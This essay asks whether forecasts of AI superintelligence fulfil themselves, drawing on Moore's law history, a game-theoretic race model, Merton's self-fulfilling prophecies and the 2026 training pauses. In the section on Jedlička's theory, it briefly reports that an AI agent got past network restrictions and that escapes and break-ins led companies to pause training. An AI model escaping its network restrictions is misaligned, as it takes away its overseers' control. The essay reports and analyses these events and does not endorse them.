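In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for such a prophecy: a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must not realize this. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this is a convention, so it is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

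If chips improve at a steady rate because every company plans for that rate, the line on the graph shows that companies can carry out a plan. It is therefore not independent evidence for the trend argument's claim that technology follows a law of its own.

### Moore's law as a plan

Gordon Moore made his forecast in 1965, when he directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum, it began as an internal document meant to encourage customers to design computers around the most advanced chips. Moore had only five data points (Mollick, 2006), from which he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. This proved quite accurate.

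Chipmakers later organized their work around such predictions. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe laboratories that worked harder when a chip looked likely to miss its predicted date. Firms used Moore's law to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments subsidized companies to keep them from falling behind. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, had already described the general pattern, in which promises about a technology turn into requirements. For example, once everyone expects a doubling, an engineer who achieves a 50% improvement would be seen as failing. This pattern became a central idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about the future affect what people build.

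Suppliers had to keep to the same schedule. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), by the historian Christophe Lécuyer, explains that Intel, which Moore co-founded, depended on other companies for its materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, and later international, roadmaps to guide the direction and pace of innovation. In an interview quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore said his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

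The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has called economics "an engine, not a camera", because economic models help to create the behaviour they describe. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* applies the idea to chips. But the people who wrote the roadmaps knew that their forecasts helped to bring about the doubling, so by Biggs's second condition the law was closer to a convention for them. "Self-fulfilling prophecy" better describes the beliefs of outsiders who thought the doubling would happen by itself. MacKenzie complained that economists and sociologists had made this mistake by treating the pattern as a natural trajectory whose causes they did not need to study.

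### What belief could not do

The law held for a decade before it had much influence. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it in 1975. Kurzweil's chart of computing speeds also starts long before Moore's forecast, with machines whose makers had no such schedule, so belief in Moore's law cannot explain those earlier gains.

Competition also kept companies on schedule. In the late 1970s the Japanese government paid 40% of the cost of a research programme in which five electronics companies worked to catch up with American chipmakers. For the next generation of memory chips, most American firms tried experimental methods and ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that without foreign competition the American delays would have postponed the whole generation.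 Instead, companies lost sales if they fell behind the usual pace or tried to get too far ahead of it. They would have faced this pressure even if their managers had never heard of Moore's law.

Physics limited the pace as well. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to use space so efficiently that designers would have little left to save. But natural background radiation disturbed these memories, so they failed, and growth slowed almost immediately. No company had done more to promote the law than Intel, yet it lost its dominance in the mid-2010s, when it struggled for years to produce its next generation of chips.

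Companies' belief that the doubling would continue therefore explains their research effort better than it explains the results. It gave them a reason to pay for the eighteenfold rise in effort that the doubling required, but it could not guarantee that smaller transistors were possible.

### Racing because others will

Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could stop progress towards the Singularity because of competition to get there first. Fisher and Severini point out that his 1983 article did not make this argument. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the two kinds Chalmers distinguishes, an explosion in intelligence and one in speed. They also argue that belief in a coming transformation itself puts people under pressure to be first.

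A small example shows how belief can start such a race. Suppose two companies can each spend $100 billion trying to build superintelligence. If it is within reach, the winner gains $500 billion and the other company loses $1,500 billion. A company that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. If superintelligence is out of reach, a company that races loses only what it spent. The best choice then depends on how likely the companies think success is:

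| Chance that superintelligence is within reach, as both companies see it | Best choice if the rival stays out | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | stay out | stay out |
| 15% | stay out | race |
| 30% | race | race |

At a 15% chance, a company that races alone loses $25 billion on average, so it would rather stay out. But if its rival races, it loses an average of $225 billion by staying out and $175 billion by joining. Each company therefore races only if it expects the other to. At 30%, each races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The companies choose according to what they believe the chance is, so a persuasive forecast could start the race even if superintelligence were impossible.

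Merton described the same process between countries that believe war is inevitable. Each treats its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat, until their preparations help to cause the war. He did not think good will or education would usually be enough to break such a circle, and looked instead to institutions such as deposit insurance. Depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to join a bank run. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28.

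AI companies have no such insurance against their rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Spending on the forecast

Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. Growth in the computing power used to train AI comes more from budgets like these than from cheaper chips, so expectations affect this trend more directly than they affected the number of transistors on a chip.

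Some companies also turn forecasts into schedules, as chipmakers did. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced it had reached the first goal, by its own definition and measurements.

Governments add to the pressure. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the US administration considers the country's AI industry critical to keeping its lead and military dominance, while China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Each country can cite the other's spending as a reason for its own, as in Merton's example.

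Biggs describes a less durable kind of self-fulfilling belief, the investment bubble. Early investors get high returns because later investors put money in, and this attracts more investors until the money runs out. AI companies' growth would be no evidence that the technology worked if they depended entirely on new investment, but they also have paying customers. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, while revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter. Demand there exceeded the company's own forecast, but this doesn't prove that all the spending will pay off, since customers may want useful software without wanting, or ever getting, superintelligence.

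Spending also can't determine how much a model improves when engineers train it with ten times as much computing power. They have to find that out by trying. People who believe the forecast can fund the experiment, but their belief doesn't affect the result.

### Could the forecast defeat itself?

Jedlička thinks that expecting the Singularity could also prevent it. He calls the disruption that this expectation causes a "social singularity", which could come before any technical breakthrough. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation is not enough.

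Jedlička developed the idea in reply to scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI with little resistance. He finds this unlikely because people have often organized against machines that threatened their work. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023, and opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. He expects workers displaced by AI to be better able to organize than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled. But he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt AI.

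The theory is hard to test because Jedlička allows that the reaction could speed up AI, restrict it or stop it, and that its timing is difficult to predict. By this definition, even the race that the forecast encourages could count as a social singularity. His claim that the forecast may defeat itself is more specific, and events in 2026 provide a first test of it.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, after an agent got past network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies were responding to escapes and break-ins that had already happened, so the pauses are weak evidence for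 a theory about the effects of expectation. Fear of what more capable systems might do may still have made the companies more cautious.

Two appeals fit the theory better. One was "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from employees of AI companies. The other was "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Amodei published on 12 September. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress among them, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

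Evaluators could help in the table's 15% case, where each company would stay out if it knew its rival had done so. They would not be enough in the 30% case, because each company would still gain by racing. Someone would have to enforce a limit, but President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. These steps could eventually help them coordinate, but they do not limit either side's pace.

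So far the pauses seem to have delayed progress more than they have slowed it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only weeks after the planned date for the version it shelved. The difference between a delay and a slowdown grows with time. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results suggest, it grows about tenfold in a year. A one-month pause would reduce that year's growth to about eightfold, but growth would be tenfold again the next year. If the doubling time rose to five months, growth would be only about fivefold every year. METR's results show no such slowdown, but they came out too soon after the September pause to reveal much about its effects.

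### When the forecasters are also the builders

The forecast may help to fulfil itself. This weakens the debunking argument, because the hopes and interests behind the belief could also help to make it true. Suppose a property developer announces that a tower will stand on an empty site. She profits if people believe her, and her enthusiasm may come from a fashion for towers. Her announcement is still good evidence that there will be a tower, because she has the money and intends to build it. Announcements by AI companies can be evidence in the same way, provided that money and effort are enough to produce what the companies promise. Nobody yet knows whether they are enough to produce superintelligence.

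Critics can therefore be right that the forecast owes its appeal to the hopes and interests of its time, and it may still come true, partly because those hopes and interests attracted funding. But if progress depends on what people believe and pay for, defenders of the forecast cannot call it inevitable. The pauses of 2026 showed that a company can choose to stop a training run.
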